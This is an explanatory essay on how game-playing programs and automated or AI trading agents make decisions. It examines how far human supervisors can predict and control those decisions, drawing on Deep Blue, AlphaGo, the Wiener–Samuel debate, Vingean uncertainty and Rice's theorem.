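# Predictability and human supervision of game-playing and automated trading systems

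## How game and trading systems decide, and what supervising them involves

Game-playing programs choose moves and automated trading systems choose orders to buy and sell, both in competition with others. Both regularly make decisions that their designers did not foresee. Sometimes the program has found something better than people know. Other times the designers stated the goal badly, their tests missed a weakness, or many programs reacted to one another in unexpected ways. A supervisor is the person or team responsible for watching the system, judging its conduct and intervening. The supervisor may not be able to tell at first which of these has happened. How much a supervisor can find out depends partly on how the system reaches its decisions.

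### How a game program chooses a move

A program could in principle play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while the board game Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. At those rates, the number of possible sequences has about 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go. A practical program therefore examines only some of the possible sequences of future moves before choosing a move, and estimates how good the position is at the point where it stops looking. "Search" here means this examination of possible sequences.

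People wrote the estimate by hand in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Deep Blue*, a 2001 paper by its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describes an evaluation with over 8,000 features, including king safety, pinned pieces and passed pawns. The score of a position is essentially a weighted sum of these features. The search then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side picks its best reply. If one move wins a pawn but lets the opponent win a rook, and another wins nothing and risks nothing, the machine plays the second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves (moves by one side), and it followed forcing lines further.

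A chess player would recognise the name of every feature in such a score, but the score as a whole can still be hard to grasp. Campbell and colleagues call the 8,000 features an "embarrassment of riches" because setting their relative values was itself a hard problem.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, reports that no scientist managed to hand-write successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead. AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, did this with two neural networks. The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time. The value network estimates the program's chance of winning from a position, a figure called the value estimate.

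AlphaGo's search combines the two, as Silver and colleagues describe. The program simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus steers the search towards plausible moves at first and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game, then uses that score to update the averages for the moves that led there. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

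AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it entirely by self-play, that is, on games it played against copies of itself, starting from random moves. One network now gives both the move probabilities **p** and the value estimate *v*. Training adjusts the network to reduce a single quantity:

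*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a value estimate that differs from the game's result *z*. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from **π**, the probabilities produced by the look-ahead search. The third keeps the parameters θ small, so that the network does not just memorise its games. Search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network makes the next round of search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

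Two of their measurements matter to anyone who has to follow such a program. A later, larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. Much of the skill therefore comes from calculation during play, which nobody can see by examining the trained network beforehand. The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network but played worse, which Silver and colleagues took as a hint that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may differ in kind from human play.

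*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method did not depend on Go. It applied a program called AlphaZero to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion hand-written chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. A supervisor can still print out the line of play that AlphaZero expects, but the score at the end of that line comes from a network rather than from a list of named features.

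### How a trading system turns data into orders

A trading system uses a strategy to turn data such as prices, volumes and news into a signal to buy or sell. Some firms write the strategy as explicit rules. Others fit a statistical model or a neural network to past data, so the system learns the link between data and signal, much as AlphaZero learns its value estimate. Before using a strategy, a firm normally runs a backtest, which is a trial on past market data.

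Suppose a fund's model forecasts that a share trading near €50 will rise. A sizing rule sets a target of 20,000 shares based on the forecast, the risk and what the fund already owns. The target goes to an execution algorithm, a program designed to buy the shares without driving up their price. It splits the 20,000 into small orders and spreads them over the day. The first is for 200 shares at no more than €50.02. A pre-trade control, an automatic check, compares the order's size and price with preset limits before letting it through to the exchange.

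The exchange keeps an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Suppose the cheapest sellers offer 300 shares at €50.02, 500 at €50.03 and 1,200 at €50.05. The exchange matches the fund's order for 200 shares with the first offer and sends back a confirmation, and the execution algorithm calculates how many shares remain to buy. If the fund had instead sent one order for 1,000 shares at any price, it would have used up the first two offers and part of the third, paying €50.031 on average and leaving the cheapest remaining offer three cents higher than before. Other traders would see that change, and any program that responds to prices could react to it.

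Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time, say at €50.00 and €50.02, and earn the difference when both sides trade. They can lose money when a run of trades in one direction leaves them holding shares as the price falls, so their programs keep revising and cancelling their offers as the market moves.

European law defines algorithmic trading broadly. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on the subject in February 2026. According to a summary on the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any individual parameter of an order, even if a human takes part in the process. Only routing an order to a venue or processing it afterwards does not count. The fund's purchase would qualify even if a manager had personally approved the 20,000 shares.

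In newer systems called AI trading agents, a large language model (a neural network that produces text in reply to text) chooses or proposes the trades. The model can read a news story or a plain-English instruction as easily as a price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes published designs that divide the work among several agents acting as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. By autumn 2025, researchers were running agents in live market conditions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) covers 21 models over 50 trading days.

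*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed account of such agents at work, comes from a laboratory that builds them and reports on two of its own fleets. In the first, 3,505 customer-funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. About every five minutes, the software around each model compiled a description of the market and the account, and the model had to answer with exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. The models ran 7.5 million times in total, and about 300,000 of those runs, or one in 25, led to an action on the blockchain. Users steered their agents with a written strategy and five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size.

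The second fleet ran from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage, the size of a position as a multiple of the money behind it. The agents also saw a list of the biggest price movers, which stopped at third place. They bought the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth. Barton and colleagues conclude that the system around the model affects the agents' behaviour more than the written strategy does. For a supervisor, this means that reading an agent's instructions is a poor way to predict what it will do. The researchers have an interest in the subject, but they also report that the second fleet lost money.

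Ordinary investors now have these systems too. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate account. An agent can use only the money deposited in that account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The Information reports that the agents can trade without a person approving each transaction, and that Robinhood counted more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the count had passed 150,000 by late September, when Robinhood was opening a simpler version to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 per account, so the figure probably includes requests for information as well as completed trades.

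### Noticing, understanding and intervening

Supervision consists of three tasks: noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, and intervening.

The Deep Blue team had time to notice, judge and intervene. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in February 1996, and the team noticed from the games that the machine had deficiencies. They then judged that the search was good enough but the evaluation was not, and identified specific problems from the Kasparov games and from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Intervening took longer because the evaluation was built into the hardware. The builders could change the weights of features but could not add new ones, so Campbell and colleagues designed a new chip. The rematch came 15 months after the first match, and the flawed evaluation harmed nobody in the meantime.

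In a market, a supervisor may have to do the same tasks within minutes. Suppose the fund's execution algorithm stops receiving the exchange's confirmations. Its count of shares bought stops rising, so it keeps buying. The supervisor notices the problem when the exchange's record of the fund's purchases no longer matches the fund's own. To understand it, the supervisor has to find the broken message link and rule out the possibility that the algorithm is buying deliberately because the model has raised its forecast. To intervene, the supervisor cancels the open orders and blocks new ones. The supervisor must then deal with the surplus shares, and selling them may lose money and push the price down.

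Anyone can switch off a system without understanding it, and may stop one that was working well. Robinhood's customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. This helps them notice problems and intervene, at least in principle, though the company warns in its own risk disclosure that the strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Customers get less help with understanding the agent's decisions, and FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, has warned that these may be hard to follow. Roberts writes that in the version announced in September, customers can also require an agent to seek their approval before each transaction. Such an approval gate, a point at which a system must wait for a person's consent, lets customers intervene before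 a trade is made, but they still have to judge whether the trade is a good one.

### Where markets differ from games

Chess and Go have fixed rules, undisputed results and a single opponent. Using only the rules, DeepMind could therefore generate millions of games through self-play and label each one correctly as won or lost. A trading firm has only one price history to learn from. Its backtest replays old prices without the market reactions that its own orders would have caused. Simulated trading at live prices has a similar flaw. In the simulated accounts of Barton and colleagues, every order went through at the current price with no slippage (the extra cost when an order moves the price), and the software closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Other firms also enter, leave and rewrite their programs, and a profitable pattern may vanish once enough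 of them trade on it.

Market results are also noisy. A sound strategy that earns 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, will lose money in about 31 years out of 100 if its returns follow a bell curve. One year's profit or loss is therefore weak evidence of whether a strategy has a fault. A supervisor in a market can't rely on returns the way Deep Blue's team could rely on a lost match, which left experts a full record of moves to examine.

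Trading losses are real and spread to other parties. Wang and Saxena point out that trades are financially irreversible and that one agent's output immediately becomes another's input. Unlike a blunder in Go, which loses the player a game, a mistaken sale can lower the price for a pension fund that has no connection with the firm that made the sale.

Responsibility differs for the same reason. During most games the designers only watch, and a move that looks wrong to them is not a reason to intervene, because intervening would defeat the purpose of the match. A trading firm has a legal duty to control its systems and to intervene when they malfunction. According to Regulation Tomorrow, for instance, the pre-trade controls in ESMA's briefing are meant to prevent erroneous orders and faulty systems from causing disorderly markets. Responsibility is less settled when a customer uses an AI agent.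 Robinhood holds its users responsible for every trade, including those an agent makes without asking, but Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

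## Unpredictable moves with predictable results

### The 1960 dispute over originality

People were arguing about whether a program can surprise its designer long before Deep Blue. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), drew his main evidence from programs that play checkers. The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel had written the best-known of these programs.

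A learning program of this kind scores a position by a weighted sum of factors, as Deep Blue later did. Wiener says the program stops playing from time to time, works out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, as opposed to those it lost, and then plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, the checkers programs could beat their programmers. Wiener concluded that the programs showed originality in their tactics and in the weights they arrived at, and that their makers no longer had fully effective control of them. He admitted that the list of factors was rigid, that the programs were still clumsy in the endgame, and that people can perhaps understand any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", though possibly too late to act on it.

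Samuel replied in the same journal in September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or follow from those by rules the programmer specified.

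Wiener was once closer to this position. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him writing in 1952 that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that Wiener's later fears had turned out to be largely unjustified, but he was judging how much harm computers had done by 1981, not whether their designers could foresee what they would do.

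The argument was already more than a century old in 1960. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) traces the mathematician Alan Turing's replies to her. In 1950 he wrote that machines took him by surprise all the time, because his own hurried calculations were often wrong, and he suggested that learning machines might be a further answer to Lovelace. He went further in a BBC broadcast a year later, saying that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would rather say that the machine had originated it than that the behaviour was implicit in the program.

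Delacroix objects that Turing replaced originality with surprise, since an unrecognised artist can do original work that surprises nobody and a machine can surprise many people while following its instructions exactly. She thinks that originating something requires an ability to question inherited rules, which present machines arguably lack, so she sides with Lovelace. Her argument about originality is good, but it doesn't make the supervisor's task easier, because an unforeseen order to sell shares has the same effect on the market whether or not it is original.

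### Rules and their consequences

Samuel and Wiener barely disagreed about the facts, but they meant different things by "put in". Both knew that a person had chosen the factors and written the rule for adjusting the weights, and neither claimed that the programmer could foresee the moves.

When a person tells a calculator to multiply 7,919 by 6,271, the instruction and the rules of arithmetic fix the answer completely, so in Samuel's sense the person has put the answer in. Most people who type the instruction still do not know that the answer is 49,660,049. Samuel was right that the rules came from the programmer. But the programmer did not know their consequences, as Wiener correctly argued, and someone who has to decide whether to intervene needs to know those consequences.

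Learning widens the gap, because the weights in a checkers program depend on games that nobody had played when the programmer wrote the rules. DeepMind gave AlphaZero even less, only the rules of the game, a network design and a training procedure. Much of what goes into an AI trading agent comes from sources other than its designers. Its language model learned from text written by many other people, and the prices come from the market. Barton and colleagues' agents, for instance, preferred the third-ranked gainer because of the length of a list, not because of any instruction.

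Samuel's sense still matters for responsibility, because a firm that wrote or chose the rules can't excuse a bad order by saying that nobody foresaw it. Chess players still argue about whether machines can be creative. ChessBase's *Creativity* maintains that machines "simply obey the rules without deviation", while ChessBase's *Machine creativity* asks whether the moves of chess engines might be early examples of real creativity.

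For the purposes of supervision, a designer does not anticipate a decision if they could not have named it beforehand with the knowledge, tools and time available. The objections to Yampolskiy's proof below will show why the definition must include tools and time. This definition is similar to a condition that Delacroix quotes from the literature on machine originality, under which neither the creator nor anyone with the creator's resources could have foreseen the behaviour.

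An unanticipated move is not necessarily surprising. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that an observation is surprising when it undermines the model a person was using, not merely when it is improbable. Suppose a designer thinks a chess program is equally likely to play any of 20 legal moves. The designer cannot anticipate which one it will play, since each has only a 5% chance, but none of them would be a surprise. It would be surprising if the program resigned in a winning position, because the designer believed it was built to win. Strong game programs make unanticipated decisions on almost every turn and surprising ones much less often.

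### Vingean uncertainty

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue. If its programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves, but none of them could play at that level. So when they built a machine that was better at chess than they were, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves. They still knew it would play to win, and they had good reason to think it would usually succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more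 capable agent will take while being confident of the result it will reach.

Confidence in the result of a game is a belief that evidence can refute. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world championship. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both men, the best one he could see. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects only his prediction of who will win, and that belief would be wrong if Mr. G kept winning.

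In his other example, a friend drives a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict the individual turns but is confident of arriving. That confidence depends on believing that the friend wants to get there, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. If any of these beliefs is false, the passenger can't reliably predict the result either.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that it is unremarkable for unpredictable moves to have a predictable result. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of guests. The result is predictable because the device picks whatever action brings it about. The reply is fair, and it separates two reasons for not knowing a system's next action. A thermostat's designer fully understands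 its rule but doesn't know the future inputs, while Deep Blue's designer can see the whole position but can't work out the best move. The execution algorithm that buys 20,000 shares over a day is mostly like the thermostat. Nobody can list its orders in the morning, because they depend on prices that don't exist yet, but the firm can reasonably expect to own about 20,000 shares by the evening.

### Measuring the two uncertainties

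Information theory gives a measure of how much a person does not know. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For 20 moves with a probability of 5% each, *H* = log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. If the same observer gives the program a 99% chance of winning, and counts a draw as a failure to win, the uncertainty about the result is

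*H* = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits

The observer is over 50 times more uncertain about the next move than about the result of the game. Over 40 such moves, the uncertainty about the program's choices would add up to 173 bits, while the uncertainty about the result would still be 0.08 bits.

Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities that the observer would have assigned to Deep Blue. On every turn the observer is equally uncertain about either player's move, but the forecasts for the game are completely different. A random player loses pieces needlessly, so a competent opponent will nearly always beat it, and if two random players meet, neither is the favourite. A list of probabilities for each move therefore omits the observer's knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on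 the result.

If Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought improbable, the observer should expect to lose sooner, because its search has probably found something the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should make the observer expect to win sooner. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is a famous example of an unlikely move from a strong program.

A supervisor can't rely on this reasoning alone, because it holds only if the program is working, and the supervisor's job is to check that. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes the program choose at random among 20 legal moves. The program then plays a move that the supervisor would expect from a working program once in 1,000 times and from a faulty one once in 20. The weights are 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for a working program and 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 for a faulty one, so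 the probability of a fault has risen from 1% to about 34%. The move is still more likely to be a good idea than a malfunction, but the supervisor now has reason to investigate.

The 99% also needs support, which can come from the program's design or its record of results. Deep Blue's programmers knew how its search compared moves, and could infer that it would play towards a win. AlphaGo Zero won 100 straight games, but a program with a true win rate of 97% would do the same about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard the record supports a rate of about 97% or more. It would take around 300 straight wins to support 99%.

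How predictable the result is depends on the opponent as well as the program. On the Elo scale, a player has an expected score of 99% (counting a draw as half a point) only against an opponent rated about 800 points lower. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in their 1997 match (Regan, 2017, *Chess and Informatics*). Its moves were no easier to predict in that match than they would have been against a club player, and nobody could have been 99% sure of the result.

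### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn the Vingean argument into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that an intelligent system will take, even if we know its goals. His proof concerns a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, and works by contradiction:

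1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, the superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy thinks developers of today's narrower programs are in the same situation. He writes that the makers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict only that their programs would try to win by any available action.

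The inference from making the same decisions to being equally smart is doubtful. Someone with a copy of the program can predict its move correctly by running the copy on the same position, even without knowing the rules of chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is doing the predicting. The theorem would then apply only to unaided people. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* does include this restriction, saying that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A firm that runs a trading program has both the program and the machine, so the restricted theorem does not cover it.

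Running a copy has practical limits, however. The copy must receive exactly the same inputs, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may still give a different answer the second time. On equally fast hardware, the copy finishes no earlier than the original, so a firm that wants to see each decision in advance has to delay the original. The delay doesn't matter in a chess game without a clock, but in a market the price may have moved by the time the copy finishes. A supervisor who knows what the program will do still has to judge whether it is a good idea.

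Time also matters for prediction without a machine. A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper to predict its moves. This is true in principle. At its average speed in the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Kasparov put his own speed at two or three positions a second, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Range against the machine*. At three a second without a break, a person would need about 240 years to work out one move. A shortage of time therefore keeps a person from predicting Deep Blue's moves. The proof doesn't mention time, so it doesn't distinguish between an impossible prediction and one that would arrive centuries late.

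### Predicting most of the moves

The proof also fails to distinguish predicting every decision from predicting most of them. If its first line supposes that a person can predict all of a system's decisions, the contradiction shows only that the person will miss at least one, and they could still get 99% right. Many decisions by a far stronger player are easy to predict. For example, when a player in check has only one legal move, a beginner and a superintelligence will both play it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and says that his result concerns the limits of such efforts.

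Experiments with Go programs give some idea of how accurate partial prediction can be. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo's policy network predicted human experts' moves 57% of the time, while a random guess among 250 legal moves would be right 0.4% of the time. In a chess position with 20 legal moves, a forecaster who gave one move a 57% chance and divided the rest evenly among the other 19 would have 2.8 bits of uncertainty, compared with 4.32 bits if all 20 moves were equally likely.

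If correct predictions were independent, a forecaster with 57% accuracy per move would predict ten moves in a row about once in 280 attempts. Even at 99% accuracy, the chance of predicting all 40 of a player's moves in a chess game would be only 67%. The misses may also fall on important moves, since the stronger player's advantage lies in the moves that the weaker player would not have chosen.

A high match rate also does not mean equal skill. DeepMind's imitation network was good at guessing experts' moves, but it was a weaker player than the self-taught network. This is evidence against inferring that a predictor is as smart as the player it predicts, at least while its predictions are imperfect. A supervisor who correctly guesses most of a system's routine decisions should not assume an equally good understanding of the unusual ones.

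### Ruling out a class of actions

Supervisors often don't need to predict a system's exact move. A beginner who faces a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Yudkowsky (2015) uses this example in *Cognitive uncontainability* to show that a system can be unpredictable in one domain and safely predictable in a wider one. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes a similar point about the far future, which is that people can work on excluding some possibilities even where forecasts are poor.

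Cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by simple rules, provide a mathematical parallel. Some are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find their detailed future state is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found shortcuts that accurately predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems, without the small details.

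For the fund that buys 20,000 shares, the useful prediction might be that no order will exceed 1,000 shares or offer more than €50.50. A pre-trade control can enforce these limits whatever orders the strategy generates. The fund also needs a limit on the total, because an algorithm that has stopped receiving confirmations could send 1,000 orders for 200 shares each, all within the per-order limits, and end up with 200,000 shares.

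Yudkowsky also cautions that every game program runs on a physical computer in a complicated world, so someone who rules out actions by thinking only about the board may overlook options outside it. He adds that a system can be hard to predict without being cleverer than its supervisor, for example because it searches among possibilities that people find difficult to think about.

### What Rice's theorem does and does not forbid

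Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to threaten even this more modest aim. Yampolskiy summarises it as stating that no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs show and others don't.

For example, no checker can correctly report for every program whether it will ever send an order for more than 1,000 shares. Suppose one could. Take any program *P* that sends no orders, and write a new program that runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, sends an order for 5,000 shares. The new program sends a large order exactly when *P* finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether *P* finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

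The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it can still be possible to prove something about a particular program. Suppose a few lines of a firm's code reject any order above 1,000 shares. An auditor who reads those lines and confirms that every order must pass through them can prove that no larger order will reach the exchange. The auditor does not need to understand the strategy that proposes the orders, even if it is a neural network with billions of parameters.

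A checker can also return "don't know" for difficult programs, and a firm can run only the programs that pass. Anyone can find out what a program does with a particular input in its first second by running it for one second. Neither method guarantees how an arbitrary strategy will behave in every future market, and for many real programs a proof may be too hard to find. Rice's theorem is therefore a reason to put simple, checkable controls around a complicated system, but it does not show that nobody can know anything about the system.

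### Whether results are predictable in trading

Wiener grouped business competition with chess and war, as activities for which nobody has a complete theory. He wrote that players in such contests rely on the record of past games and must judge how far back it is still relevant, because policies go out of fashion and opponents change theirs. A trading firm faces this problem whenever it chooses how many years of prices to use in a backtest. Even if the firm judges well, its results are much less certain than the outcome of a game between unequal players.

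The sound strategy from the previous section, which loses money in about 31 years out of 100, leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether next year will bring a profit. That is close to the 1 bit of a coin toss and about 11 times the 0.08 bits in the chess example. If the years are independent and the strategy keeps its advantage, the chance of being ahead overall reaches 99% after about 22 years, though few firms could count on an advantage lasting that long.

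Results are more predictable when a system makes many small trades. Imagine a market maker that completes 10,000 trades a day and earns an average of €1 on each, with a standard deviation of €50. If the trades are independent, the daily profit averages €10,000 with a standard deviation of €5,000, and the firm makes money on about 98 days out of 100. If a sudden fall in prices affects all the trades in the same way, the gains and losses no longer cancel out. The standard deviation rises to €500,000, and the chance of a profit drops to about 51%, even if the average gain stays the same. The supervisor can then no longer rely on a predictable result, although this is when it would be most useful.

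How a trading program makes its profit also matters. In chess, all legal sequences of moves that end in checkmate are equally good. But a trading firm can make the same €1 million by buying underpriced shares, by taking a risk that could have ruined it, or by illegally misleading other traders with orders it means to cancel. Someone who is confident of the profit may still not know which of these the program will do. Similarly, the airport passenger can predict that the car will arrive on time without knowing whether the driver will stop at red lights. Where the method matters as much as the result, a supervisor has to watch the individual actions or at least rule out the unacceptable ones.

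At present, it is hard to be confident even that an AI trading agent will make a profit. The second fleet of Barton and colleagues lost money, and *LiveTradeBench* covers only 50 trading days. Over 50 days, the sound strategy above would show a profit about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a strategy that has no advantage and whose returns are symmetrical around zero. One such trial is not enough to tell the two apart. When an agent with such a short record makes an unexpected purchase, its owner therefore lacks the grounds that Deep Blue's programmers had for assuming that an unexpected move was a good one.

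## Surprising moves that turn out to be strong

AlphaGo's designers had a short but good record to judge it by. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. A commentator took one of its moves in game two for a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game. It lost game four after making a real mistake. Spectators were baffled by its play in both games and could not easily tell whether a strange move was strong or a mistake.

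### How a program reaches a move that experts reject

AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games, so it suggests moves that people would play. A program that always followed the top suggestion would seldom shock an expert, but the search can overrule it, because a move's average result *Q* counts as well as the bonus *u* for moves that the network favours. Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability *P* of 1 in 10,000:

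1. The move's bonus is tiny, so the search tries likelier moves first, and their bonuses shrink.
2. As long as all moves seem equally good, the search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to *P*. The unlikely move therefore gets its first try after about 10,000 simulations.
3. If that try scores badly, the search leaves the move alone for a long time. If it scores clearly better than the alternatives, the search comes back to it, because the likelier moves have had so many tries that their bonuses no longer make up the difference.
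4. Further simulations look for the opponent's best replies. If one of them refutes the move, *Q* falls and the search goes elsewhere.
5. If *Q* stays high, the unlikely move collects the most visits and the program plays it.

A professional also starts from a few plausible moves, but never has time to work far down the list of candidates. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37, the most famous of these surprising moves, must have had a very high average result to overcome its low starting probability. Bailey adds that the simulations involve some chance, so a second search of the same position might give a different answer.

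The good score in step 3 depends on self-play. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner of games that AlphaGo played against itself, so the network can rate a position highly even if no expert would have aimed for it. A program that only imitates experts learns to avoid whatever they avoid, whether or not they are right. In self-play, a strange move that keeps winning becomes more common, and the program builds on it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, quotes AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver describing this process as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other.

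AlphaGo also maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose one move leads to a 2-point win in 95 games out of 100 and a 2-point loss in the other 5, while another leads to a 20-point win in 85 games and a 20-point loss in 15. AlphaGo plays the first move, although its average margin is 1.8 points and the second's is 14. Someone judging the game by territory sees the program give away 12 points for nothing. According to the website Go Game Guru, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Go master salvages a victory*, AlphaGo seemed to estimate its chance of winning more accurately than the best human players and could therefore accept losses that they would not. Late in game two, commentators took its 167th move for an outright blunder. The professional An Younggil suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

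### Move 37 in game two

On 10 March 2016, in game two against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Black's 37th move as a shoulder hit, which presses an opposing stone towards the edge of the board from a diagonally adjacent point. David Silver recalls that players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. According to a Wired passage quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016), AlphaGo was also abandoning a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play there.

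Within seconds of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, one commentator said, "I thought it was a mistake," according to an extract on Founding Fuel from a book by Kartik Hosanagar. Silver says some players wondered whether the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. *Learning to Play* reports that Fan Hui wrote down "Here?!" Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

DeepMind's staff were also puzzled. Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo, was watching in the London office as his colleague Lucas Baker explained the games. Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback and said he would not expect such a move in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be.

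The designers did have the program's figures. Google reported that, on its data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the program's estimate of its chance of winning had been high from about the middle of the game, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Neither of these explains why the move was good. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Hassabis said at the press conference he was pleased that AlphaGo had played surprising and beautiful moves "according to the commentators".

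After the match, Fan Hui looked at the data and found that AlphaGo had not been considering its 37th move a few turns earlier. The program found it only after Lee's 36th move, which placed the stone that the 37th pressed against and so helps explain the timing. A supervisor who had printed out AlphaGo's expected line of play a few turns earlier would still have had no warning of the move.

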